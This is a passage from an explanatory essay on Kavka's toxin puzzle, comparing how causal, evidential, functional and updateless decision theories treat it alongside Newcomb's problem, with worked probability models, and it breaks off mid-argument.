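# How updateless and functional decision theories treat the toxin puzzle

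## The toxin puzzle and what is needed to analyse it

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about intention and rational choice. The philosopher Gregory Kavka published it in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink an unpleasant toxin the following afternoon. If you have that intention, you receive the money before you are due to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. Once you have been paid, should you drink the toxin?

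The obvious answer is no, since drinking would only make you sick for a day. But if you can foresee that you won't drink, you seem unable to form the intention that earns the money. Functional decision theory and updateless decision theory, two recent accounts of rational choice, assess the procedure or policy behind an act instead of the act on its own, so they can give a reason to drink where older theories give none. How good that reason is depends a good deal on what the billionaire's device detects.

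### Kavka's case

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will determine whether you have that intention. Your spouse, a biochemist, confirms that the toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but would not endanger your life or have lasting effects. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking, and you can check that it is there. Your daughter, a lawyer, has read the documents and confirms that the payment does not depend on whether you drink, so you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

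You cannot win the money by planning to pour the toxin away after you are paid, because someone who has that plan at midnight does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars, so you might plan to drink after all. But by the afternoon the transaction is over, and drinking cannot affect it. Intending to drink now and changing your mind after midnight also fails if the change of mind is part of the plan, because you still do not intend to drink and, as Kavka remarks, at most intend to intend.

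Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests binding yourself to drink. You could promise someone who would never release you that you will drink, sign away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would give you a new reason to drink, and with it a sincere intention, but the contract forbids them all. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, and forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to yourself might work if you never broke such promises, but Kavka stipulates that you sometimes do. You end up gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink the toxin.

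The puzzle rules out outside incentives because they would change the payoffs of the afternoon, and hypnosis and forgetting because they would bypass your reasoning. Without these, you can get the million only through how you reason about the offer itself. An argument for drinking that assumes a penalty for not drinking, such as a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation, therefore applies to a different case.

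### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Kavka traces the difficulty partly to the nature of intentions. If they were inner performances, like orders you give yourself, you could perform one at midnight. There would also be no problem if intentions were simply decisions, and decisions were acts of will fully under your control. Kavka thinks it better to see intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons, where a reason is some feature of the act, or of its possible consequences, that you value. Drinking the toxin has no such feature and would make you sick for a day, so you have no reason on which to base an intention to drink it. Kavka argues that your reasons for action limit what you can intend, just as your evidence prevents you from believing whatever you like.

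Levy sets out the reasoning in *On the Rationalist*. Tomorrow afternoon you will have no good reason to drink the toxin and a substantial reason not to, which is the pain it would cause. You recognize this tonight. You cannot intend to do what you rightly believe to be fundamentally irrational, so you cannot form the intention or win the money. Levy grants that this conflicts with the intuition that you surely could form the intention for a million dollars.

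The puzzle depends mostly on the premise that a rational person will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. If such a person did have a reason to drink, even with the money already in the bank, the obstacle to intending to drink would be gone. Kavka treats the premise as evident because he looks for reasons only in the act and its consequences. Functional and updateless decision theorists look for reasons elsewhere, so they can dispute the premise.

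Kavka also points out that you have no reason to drink but "at least a million reasons" to intend to. We judge an intention partly by the consequences of having it and partly by whether the intended act is rational. These judgements usually agree, but here they conflict. Kavka concludes that you must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of your rationality, such as your correct belief that you don't need to drink to get the money. He had made similar points in a 1978 article on deterrence, where the intentions were conditional. The toxin case extends them to an unconditional intention to do a simple thing within your power.

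Kavka's claim is more cautious than some retellings suggest. He writes that you cannot form the intention "or have extreme difficulty doing so", and he never says whether you get rich. But he states without qualification that, when the afternoon comes, you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a very good reason not to.

### Newcomb's problem

By then, decision theorists had been arguing for more than a decade over a case with a similar structure. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted yours. It put the million in the opaque box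 if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. In Nozick’s version, the prediction is "almost certainly" correct.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whether or not the million is in the box, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, and giving up the $1,000 cannot put the million there. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000. Each argument looks conclusive to the people who accept it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

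Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives an argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so, the argument goes, you should follow it. One-boxers do end up richer, but two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than people in economy, and flying business class is not what made them rich. One-boxers reply that this comparison misses an odd feature of the case, which is that the predictor responds to how you choose, and how you choose is up to you.

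### Four theories of choice

Decision theories disagree about how to calculate an act's expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities must reflect some connection between what you do and what happens. For example, a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or not has ignored that studying makes passing more likely. The theories differ in how they account for this connection.

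**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** takes the act as evidence. The probability of each state of the world *s* is its probability conditional on your performing act *a*:

EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a* and *s*)

Here U is the utility of the result, and the sum runs over all the states. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing to 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT favours one box by a wide margin. (Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the same case and print $999,000 for the evidential value of one-boxing. This must be a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same probabilities a few pages later.)

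**Causal decision theory (CDT)** counts only what the act brings about. Among the several formulations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, David Lewis's is the easiest to use:

CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*k*) × U(*a* and *k*)

Each *k* is a full hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. You cannot influence which of these hypotheses is true, so their probabilities stay the same whichever act you consider. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses reduce to "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". If *q* is your probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so it is the better choice under CDT.

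Whenever an act correlates with the rest of the world only through what it causes, EDT and CDT agree. They part company when the correlation has some other source, and Newcomb's problem is not the only example. Schwarz considers a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Let smoking add 1 unit of utility and cancer subtract 10, and let the probability of cancer be 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't. EDT puts smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so you should abstain. By CDT's lights you should smoke, since abstaining cannot remove the gene. Here it is CDT that looks sensible to many people, including many who would take one box. (Defenders of EDT reply that once you have noticed your desire to smoke, acting on it tells you nothing further about your genes, and then their theory lets you smoke too.)

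According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory can allow that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, even though one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Kavka says something very similar about the toxin, with intention in place of disposition. His puzzle challenges this combination of views by raising the question of whether a clear-headed person can acquire the profitable disposition while knowing that the act it leads to will be a mistake.

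Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, you choose the output of your decision function that would give the best result wherever that function's output matters, including in the mind of a predictor who has modelled you accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They agree with causal decision theory (CDT) that you may smoke in cases like the smoking gene, where nothing is modelling your decision.

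**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** grew out of Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Under UDT, you use the beliefs you held before observing anything to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each observation you might make. You then follow that policy, so seeing a million dollars in your account is not by itself a reason to reconsider what to do.

### Putting numbers on the case

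Calculating with Kavka's puzzle requires three quantities. The payment M is $1,000,000, as in the original. The other two values are assumptions. The cost c of a day's illness, expressed in money, is $10,000, and the scanner's accuracy p is 0.99. Kavka says only that you would gladly put up with the illness for the million, which implies only that c is less than M. He describes you as a cognitive scientist and a former student of the scanner's inventor, with "no doubt" that it will read you correctly, so his p is effectively 1.

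There are good reasons to relax the assumption that the scanner is perfect. With a perfect scanner, some situations have probability zero, such as having the million without ever having intended to drink the toxin, and EDT's formula then doesn't define a value for acts that presuppose them. A small error rate avoids this problem and makes the scanner more like Nozick's almost-certain predictor. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (2024) sets a precedent by replacing Kavka's scanner with a lie detector that sometimes misses lies, and calculates the expected payoff of lying about one's intention.

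Let p be the probability of a correct reading both when the intention is present and when it is absent. Someone who has no intention of drinking then has a 1 per cent chance of getting the million through an error, which is worth (1 − p) × M = $10,000. That this equals c is an accident of the round numbers. Assume also that utility is proportional to money, which is false of most people offered a million dollars but keeps the arithmetic simple. The possible results are these:

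| | Scanner finds the intention | Scanner finds no intention |
|---|---|---|
| You drink | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| You do not drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In each column, you do better by c if you don't drink the toxin, just as a two-boxer does better by $1,000 in each column of Newcomb's table. The four results rank in the same order for any c between zero and M, so someone who would value avoiding the illness at more than the assumed $10,000 can use a higher figure within that range.

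The table doesn't show how your drinking, or your being the sort of person who would drink, is related to which column you are in, so the analysis has to start with the scanner. Kavka's machine detects an intention at midnight, whereas Newcomb's predictor forecasts the act itself. The machine may be right about intentions 99 times in 100 and still be a poor guide to who drinks, if many people sincerely intend to drink and then change their minds. Until we specify how strongly midnight intentions correlate with afternoon acts, neither EDT nor FDT has a definite probability to work with.

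Once we have specified exactly how the scanner works, we need to apply each theory at two times. Before midnight, you have not yet faced the scanner, and how you reason may still affect whether you get paid. By the afternoon, you know whether you were paid, and you only have to decide whether to drink the toxin. A theory's recommendations may well differ between the two times, and a person who expects this at midnight faces the problem Kavka described. We can then use both sets of recommendations to compare the toxin puzzle with Newcomb's problem and with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she believes he will pay her once he is safe.

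## Deciding whether the puzzle is a Newcomb problem

Not drinking the toxin gives a better outcome whatever the scanner has found, just as two-boxing does whatever the predictor expected. One-boxers usually end up richer than two-boxers, but it is much less clear that people who drink usually end up richer than people who don't. That depends on what the scanner detects and how often people who intend to drink go on to do it.

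### Matching the parts

The scanner takes the place of the predictor, and the money in your bank account that of the million in the opaque box. Drinking the toxin corresponds to taking one box, because both mean accepting a small loss that can no longer affect the large prize.

| Newcomb's problem | Toxin puzzle |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Scanner |
| $1,000,000 in the opaque box | $1,000,000 in your account |
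| Taking one box | Drinking |
| Taking both boxes | Not drinking |
| The extra $1,000 | The illness you avoid, worth c |

Goldstein and Cave line the cases up in the same way in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem*. They call the best result in each game the jackpot. You win it in the toxin puzzle by intending to drink and then not drinking, and in Newcomb's problem by taking both boxes when the predictor expected you to take one. Their transparent box holds $10,000, which happens to equal c, instead of the usual $1,000. Each result in the toxin puzzle is therefore the corresponding result in Newcomb's problem minus $10,000. For example, a player who takes both boxes and finds the million gets $1,010,000, while someone who receives the million and doesn't drink the toxin gets $1,000,000. Subtracting the same amount from every result doesn't change which act has the higher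 expected value, so any difference between the two problems must be in how the payment is connected with the act, or in what you know when you act.

Goldstein and Cave note that Newcomb's predictor forecasts the player's decision, and the player tries to work out the forecast, whereas the billionaire in the toxin puzzle only has to watch. They think this difference is insignificant because the player's reasoning goes round in circles in both games. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the player feels trapped, but the difference matters a good deal for calculating what to do, because the forecast ties the million to the player's choice.

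### What the scanner might detect

Suppose the scanner responds to a passing mental state, such as a vivid feeling of resolve at midnight. Kavka's agent tries to produce something like this when he grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink. You could perhaps bring on such a state at the right moment and have no inclination to drink by breakfast. Detecting it would then give almost no evidence about whether you will drink that afternoon, and the million would be easy to earn.

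A scanner could instead detect a settled policy, a rule you have adopted for what to do in the afternoon. This is closest to Kavka's own view of intentions. It also explains why a secret plan to change your mind disqualifies you, since that plan is part of your policy. Most people with a settled policy of drinking will presumably drink, but some won't. Goldstein and Cave point out that intending to do something doesn't guarantee doing it, and give the example of a man who sincerely means to drink but trips over a cat and spills the toxin. Reconsideration is a more serious threat than accidents. You might go to bed fully expecting to drink, find the money in the morning, and reconsider.

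Finally, the device might predict the act itself, using any relevant evidence it can find in your brain at midnight. It would then be Newcomb's predictor. It would not pay someone who sincerely intends to drink but will lose her nerve at the last moment, although the contract in the original puzzle would.

In practice, a scanner that reads policies may not differ much from one that forecasts acts, because a forecast has to be based on something. In Goldstein and Cave's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a psychologist who tests the contestants before the show to find out which choice they lean towards and how resolute they are. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) also traces the predictor's success to the player's psychology, which shapes both the prediction and the choice. (Wolfgang Spohn represents a related idea with causal graphs.) A predictor of this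 kind reads a disposition and infers the act from it. A policy-reading scanner only reads the disposition, so its verdict is a good guide to what people will do in the afternoon to the extent that they stick to their policies.

### How closely payment goes with drinking

Let *r* be the prior probability that you form the intention to drink, *f* the follow-through (the probability that someone who intends to drink does), and *g* the probability that someone without the intention drinks anyway. As before, *p* is the scanner's accuracy about intentions. For illustration, suppose that *r* = 0.5, *f* = 0.9, *g* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.99, and that the billionaire makes the offer to 20,000 people.

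| | Drink | Drinkers who get the money | Do not drink | Non-drinkers who get the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 who intend to drink | 9,000 | 8,910 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 10,000 who do not | 100 | 1 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Everyone | 9,100 | 8,911 | 10,900 | 1,089 |

Of the 9,100 people who drink, 8,911 have the money, so the probability of payment given drinking is about 0.98. Among those who don't drink it is 1,089 out of 10,900, or about 0.10. The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the general formulas:

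P(paid | drink) = [*r f* p + (1 − *r*) *g* (1 − p)] / [*r f* + (1 − *r*) *g*]

P(paid | not drink) = [*r* (1 − *f*) p + (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − p)] / [*r* (1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)]

In each formula, the denominator is the overall chance of the act, and the numerator is the chance of the act together with payment. Both formulas assume that the scanner's verdict depends only on the midnight intention and does not affect whether you drink. A scanner that forecasts the act with accuracy p gives the same result as setting *f* = 1 and *g* = 0. The two probabilities are then p and 1 − p. With 99 per cent accuracy, they are 0.99 and 0.01, as in Newcomb's problem with an equally accurate predictor.

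If we write *d* for the overall chance of drinking, the first probability minus the second comes to

(2p − 1) × *r* (1 − *r*) (*f* − *g*) / [*d* (1 − *d*)]

The important factor is *f* − *g*. Payment goes with drinking only if people who intend to drink do so more often than people who don't. Here is what happens as follow-through drops and the other three values stay the same:

| Follow-through | P(paid given drinking) | P(paid given not drinking) |
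|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The middle column barely changes at first, because almost nobody drinks without having intended to. The link weakens mainly because more people collect the money without drinking. When follow-through reaches 0.01, intenders drink no more often than anyone else, and the link is gone, even though the scanner is still 99 per cent accurate. If no intender ever drinks, the few people who do drink are all non-intenders, and they get the money only if the scanner makes an error.

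Kavka's argument also bears on *r*, the chance of forming the intention. If he is right that a clear-headed person finds it extremely difficult to form the intention, 0.5 is much too high. With *r* = 0.01 and the original follow-through of 0.9, the probability of payment is about 0.48 for drinkers and 0.01 for everyone else. If nobody can form the intention, the probability is 0.01 for both groups, because people are paid only when the scanner makes a mistake. So anyone who treats the puzzle as a Newcomb problem assumes that at least some people in your position can intend to drink, which is part of what Kavka disputes.

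The link does not have to be strong, though. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the predictor in Newcomb's problem need not be much better than random if the stakes are high enough. With Nozick's amounts, one-boxing has the higher value when we treat the act as evidence and the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, applies this standard and argues that Newcomb problems are feasible in real life, without fantastic elements (though Neal thinks you should take both boxes in them). By the same standard, the two probabilities in the toxin puzzle have to differ by more than c/M, or one percentage point. With a follow-through of only 0.1, they still differ by about 42 points. Frequent changes of mind therefore don't stop the puzzle from being a Newcomb problem, as long as intenders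 remain noticeably more likely to drink than other people.

### The evidence that Kavka's agent lacks

Kavka anticipated this line of thought. As midnight approaches, the agent in his puzzle remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won the million if and only if they drank. But his nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has received the offer before. In parentheses, Kavka adds an alternative in which the nephew finds that past winners drank less often than past losers.

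Some of these discoveries would do more damage than others. The first person to receive the offer has no record from which to estimate *r*, *f* and *g*, but *f* and *g* may still differ. She knows something about how often people in general, and she in particular, carry out their intentions. If she believes that she usually does what she intends, she can expect payment and drinking to go together.

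The discovery about past winners is much worse news. If the scanner is right more often than not and its verdicts did not affect who drank, the discovery implies that intenders drank less often than non-intenders. Suppose that 5 per cent of intenders drank (a follow-through of 0.05), compared with 10 per cent of non-intenders. With the other values unchanged, the probability of payment is 0.34 for those who drank and 0.51 for those who did not. Drinking would then be evidence that you had not won. Kavka doesn't explain why people who had won nothing would drink a toxin, and it is hard to think of a good reason. But the story is consistent, and it shows that a scanner can be excellent at detecting intentions even when the people it identifies as intending to drink are less likely to drink than the others.

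Even so, a record of what other people did may not tell you much about yourself. Viger and colleagues argue that a Newcomb player should rely on the predictor's record only if its success isn't due to luck, because a run of lucky guesses is no assurance that the next will be right. Similar caution applies to the nephew's discovery, because the past winners may have been people who change their minds easily. Someone who nearly always does what she has decided to do would have grounds for using a higher follow-through rate in her own case.

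Other versions of the puzzle give the player more encouraging statistics, but these settle less than they seem to. Goldstein's *Examining boxing and toxin* describes a player who knows that in at least 95 per cent of cases where someone refrains from a voluntary act, an intention to refrain came first. That intention could have formed only ten minutes before the time for drinking, so the statistic is weaker evidence than it seems that people who don't drink never intended to. A person who intends at midnight to drink and changes her mind at noon fits Goldstein's generalization and still gets the money. To connect payment with drinking, we need to know how often the midnight intention lasts until the afternoon.

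Goldstein and Cave imagine a billionairess who places side bets against players winning the jackpot, and who wins 99 times out of 100. We can infer from her record that people rarely get the million without drinking, but not why. Perhaps most people who intend to drink go through with it, which would make the case very like Newcomb's. But her record would look the same if hardly anyone managed to form the intention, in which case we could infer nothing from it about whether people who intend to drink follow through.

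### Seeing the money before you act

The two problems also differ in what you know when you choose. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) specifies that the agent in Newcomb's problem understands the set-up but does not know which prediction the predictor has made. In the toxin puzzle, you can check your bank balance at 10 a.m. and decide hours later whether to drink the toxin. The puzzle is therefore closer to the transparent Newcomb problem, in which you can see what is in both boxes before you choose.

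In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues for taking both boxes in this version. You can see what is in them, so you are guaranteed $1,000 more if you take both. He accepts that one-boxers nearly always leave richer, but still thinks taking both is rational. The same argument applies directly to the toxin. Once the million is in your account, you are better off by c if you don't drink, and you no longer need to estimate anything.

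Once you have looked, the figures of 0.98 and 0.10 no longer apply to you. They are the probabilities that you won, given only whether you drank. You already know that you won, so your probability of payment is 1 whether you drink or not. An argument for drinking in the afternoon therefore cannot rest on drinking being evidence that you were paid.

Looking at the balance may also distort the figures. The formulas assume that the scanner's verdict has no effect on who drinks, but people who find no money in their accounts will probably leave the toxin alone. If all of them do, everyone who drinks will have been paid, even if the scanner gives its verdicts at random. Payment would then correlate with drinking simply because people check for the money before they drink. To find out whether the scanner tracks what people will do, we have to ask how someone would act if the money were there.

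The published definitions of the transparent problem differ on this point. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used an early version of it to argue that Newcomb's game rewards irrationality. Viger and colleagues, who call it the look-first scenario, count four strategies, because a player who can see the boxes may let her choice depend on what she finds. Carried over to the toxin, these are:

| Policy | If the money is there | If it is not |
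|---|---|---|
| Always drink | Drink | Drink |
| Never drink | Don't drink | Don't drink |
| Drink only if paid | Drink | Don't drink |
| Drink only if unpaid | Don't drink | Drink |

Suppose the scanner simply forecasts whether you will drink, and pays you if it predicts that you will. If someone drinks only if paid, either forecast will come true, so the scanner effectively determines whether she gets the money. The forecast is always wrong for someone who drinks only if unpaid. Viger and colleagues raise the same difficulty about Newcomb's predictor. They conclude that the scenario in which the player looks first is inconsistent with a 99 per cent success rate, unless we add that players who defy the prediction in this way are rare.

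The definition in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) avoids this trouble because its predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that you would take one box *upon seeing the million*. A toxin scanner that worked the same way would pay you if and only if it predicted that you would drink upon finding the money in your account. It can be right about all four policies, and it pays those who would always drink and those who would drink only if paid.

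It is harder to say whether Kavka's scanner would pay someone who intends to drink only if she finds the money. Read strictly, the offer excludes her, because it requires an unconditional intention to drink. But paying her would satisfy her condition, so if the test is whether winners go on to drink, there is no reason to exclude her. An analysis of the puzzle has to stipulate which rule applies, because the two differ on who gets paid.

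Even with this settled, the transparent problem is not a perfect match. A Newcomb player may first hear of the game when the boxes are in front of her and the prediction has been made, whereas Kavka's agent learns of the offer before midnight and has several hours to try to become someone who will be paid. He faces a problem about what to intend as well as what to do, and it is easy to overlook the connection between the two in a calculation.

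### A model with no afternoon decision

Leonard Wapner's *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* illustrates how this can happen. In its version, the billionaire makes the offer on Monday, a brain-scanning lie detector tests you on Tuesday, you receive any money on Wednesday, and you drink or don't drink on Thursday. You choose whether to intend to drink and whether to tell the truth about your intention. The detector's specificity is the probability that it recognizes a true statement, and its sensitivity is the probability that it recognizes a lie. You get the money if the detector concludes that you intend to drink.

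This gives four options. If *s* is the probability that the detector judges your statement correctly, intending to drink is worth *s*M − c and not intending to is worth (1 − *s*)M, where *s* is the specificity if you tell the truth and the sensitivity if you lie. Wapner's example uses a specificity of 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a cost of $100,000 for the illness:

| | Tell the truth | Lie |
|---|---|---|
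| Intend to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Do not intend to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The best option is to intend to drink and say so. If the detector is equally accurate about truths and lies, and the illness costs $10,000, any accuracy above 50.5 per cent makes intending to drink the better choice. Wapner puts the accuracy of real lie detectors at between 70 and 80 per cent.

Yet Wapner calls this best option irrational for the same reason Kavka gives, which is that a rational person knows that on Thursday she will see no point in drinking, so she cannot honestly intend to. That leaves her with the bottom row of the table, where her best hope is to lie and get away with it. Someone who wrongly believed that drinking could influence the past would have a far better chance of the million. Wapner concludes that the model fails, and that its failure shows how rationality limits mathematical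 models of the mind.

The best option looks irrational because the model and Wapner's discussion of Thursday make opposite assumptions about whether you will drink. In the model, you can freely choose the intention on Tuesday, as you might pick a box, and the payoff for intending always includes the full harm of the illness. The model has no separate choice on Thursday, so it in effect assumes a follow-through of 1. Wapner's discussion assumes that a rational person's follow-through is 0.

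Adding a choice on Thursday would not be enough to repair the model. If you could still pick any intention you liked, the best plan in Wapner's example would be to intend to drink, say so, and then not drink, for an expected $900,000. But Kavka rules out that plan at the start. A better model would make the intentions you can have on Tuesday depend on what you will do on Thursday. We would then need a theory of what a rational person does on Thursday to work out which of the four options are open to her.

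## Working out what causal and evidential decision theory recommend

What you can intend at midnight depends on what you expect to do the next afternoon, so it is easiest to start with the afternoon, when the vial is in front of you, and work backwards. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend the same action at that point. Their recommendations can differ earlier in the day, but only if you lack information that Kavka's agent has.

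### At the vial, with the balance known

In Kavka's case, you know your bank balance by the time you have to decide whether to drink. Drinking can only reduce your payoff by c, so CDT recommends not drinking.

EDT gives the same answer, because once you have seen the balance, your act is no longer evidence about it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, makes the same point about transparent boxes, where EDT recommends taking both. When he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both were transparent. They argued that committing yourself to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. That argument is most convincing before the prediction is made, and the corresponding argument in the toxin puzzle applies at midnight,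 hours before you would drink.

With a single offer and the money already in the bank, then, neither theory gives you a reason to drink. (Pittard, in *Evil and God's Toxin Puzzle*, finds that EDT does provide one in a version that uses coin tosses, but only if the billionaire repeats the offer.)

### Before you know the balance

Suppose the bank's website is down all day, and you have to decide whether to drink the toxin without knowing whether you won. Let *q* be your probability that the money has arrived. Under CDT, drinking is worth *q*M − c and not drinking is worth *q*M. In the earlier example of 20,000 people, half have the money, so *q* is 0.5 and the values are $490,000 and $500,000. A different *q* would change both figures by the same amount.

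For EDT, we need the probabilities of payment given each act, which come from the same example. To three decimal places, the calculation is:

Drinking: 0.979 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $969,000

Not drinking: 0.100 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

EDT therefore recommends drinking, by about $869,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theories as disagreeing over whether to choose auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, or efficacious acts, which help to produce one. Drinking is highly auspicious here, since most people who drink turn out to be rich, but it produces only a day's illness.

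EDT's recommendation to drink also depends on your not knowing whether you have the money. If the website comes back before you drink, you will see either a million dollars or nothing, and in both cases EDT will then recommend not drinking. So you can prefer to drink while knowing that checking your account would change your mind, whatever it showed. An exercise in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how odd this is. Before you choose in Newcomb's problem, the demon who made the prediction threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay £100,000. EDT recommends paying, because you will take both boxes if you see the contents, and with a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, two-boxing is worth £51,000 and one-boxing £950,000.

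By the same reasoning, a follower of EDT could pay up to about $869,000 to keep the bank's website down, assuming that looking at it wouldn't change how well her act predicts payment. A follower of CDT would pay nothing, because she won't drink either way. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information, and critics of EDT can fairly point to the website as an example.

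### The tickle defence

The $969,000 is what drinking is worth to someone who does not know whether she intended to drink the night before. Most people who had tried to win the million dollars would remember what they had intended, and that memory changes the calculation.

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the general idea in 1982 to defend EDT against Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains its name, the tickle defence, with an imaginary case. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Your choice would otherwise be evidence about the box, but once you notice whether you feel the tickle, your choice provides no further evidence. Nobody gets such a tickle, but Eells argued that knowing your own beliefs and desires also stops your choice from being further evidence about the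 box.

Khan sets out the argument in probabilities. Let T be a full description of your beliefs and desires, let C be the common cause of your choice and the prediction, and let A be an act. Eells assumed that C can influence what you do only through your beliefs and desires. Given T, then, C makes no difference to how likely you are to perform A:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

If you know your beliefs and desires completely, T has probability 1 and we can drop it from the equation:

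P(A | C) = P(A | not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so A is no evidence about C. A is also no evidence about the prediction, because the two were connected only through C. The million is therefore equally likely whether you take one box or both, so EDT recommends taking both, as CDT does.

In the toxin puzzle, the common cause is easier to find. It is the midnight intention, which affects both the scanner's verdict and your chance of drinking, and you may simply remember whether you had it. In the example of 20,000 people, 99 per cent of those who intended to drink have the money, whether or not they went on to drink. Among people without the intention it is 1 per cent, again whether they drank or not. If you know what you intended, the evidential values are:

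| What you remember | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink | $980,000 | $990,000 |
| You didn't intend to drink | $0 | $10,000 |

In both rows you do better by c if you don't drink. The much larger gap in favour of drinking came from mixing people who had intended to drink with people who hadn't. Nearly everyone who drank had intended to, while most of those who didn't drink had never intended to.

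One reply is that the defence requires more self-knowledge than people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection from David Lewis and John Pollock, who point out that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should give them correct advice too. The toxin puzzle makes the objection quite plausible, because someone who tells herself at midnight that she will drink the toxin may not know whether she has formed an intention or only said the words.

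A small doubt about whether you intended to drink is enough for EDT to recommend drinking again. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you had the intention, and that people in your position follow through at the same rates as before. Out of 100,000 such people, 99,000 had the intention, and 9,900 of those don't drink. The other 1,000 did not have it, and 990 of them don't drink. So one in eleven of those who don't drink never had the intention, compared with one in a hundred of the whole group. The probability of payment is about 0.99 given drinking and 0.90 given not drinking, so drinking is worth about $980,000 and not drinking about $901,000. With these numbers, EDT recommends not drinking only if you are at least about 99.9 per cent sure that you had the intention.

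The objection is a good reply, but it matters only while the balance is unknown. It also fits a limit that the encyclopedia reports in Simon Huttegger's work. Huttegger reconciles the two theories by modelling deliberation step by step, but he notes that they may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A scanner that can read your intention better than you can is such a predictor.

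The calculation from memory also assumes that the scanner responds only to whether you have the intention. If it responded to how firm the intention was, people with firm intentions would be more likely both to get the money and to drink. Drinking would then still be some evidence that you got the money, even if you remembered intending to drink. This assumption is called a conjunctive fork, meaning that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once we know whether the cause is present. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend EDT without it and rely on assumptions about rational deliberation instead.

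Richard Jeffrey's revision of EDT, which Khan also describes, does not require you to remember anything about midnight. Jeffrey proposed judging an act by the probabilities you expect to have once you have decided. Suppose you have decided to drink, and that carrying out the decision would tell you nothing more about your midnight intention. Your probability of having been paid is then 0.979 whether or not you drink, so drinking is worth $969,000 and not drinking is worth $979,000. If you have decided not to drink, not drinking is worth $100,000 and drinking is worth $90,000, so only the decision not to drink still looks best after you have made it.

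### Reasoning backwards to midnight

At midnight, on both theories, the intention is well worth having. Someone who has it and drinks nine times out of ten can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 − 0.9 × $10,000 = $981,000. Someone without it can expect $9,900, allowing for a 1 per cent chance that she drinks anyway. The probabilities are the same on both theories here because the intention both causes the scanner's result and is evidence of it.

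The difficulty is in getting the intention. For a follower of CDT who knows that she is one, the reasoning runs like this:

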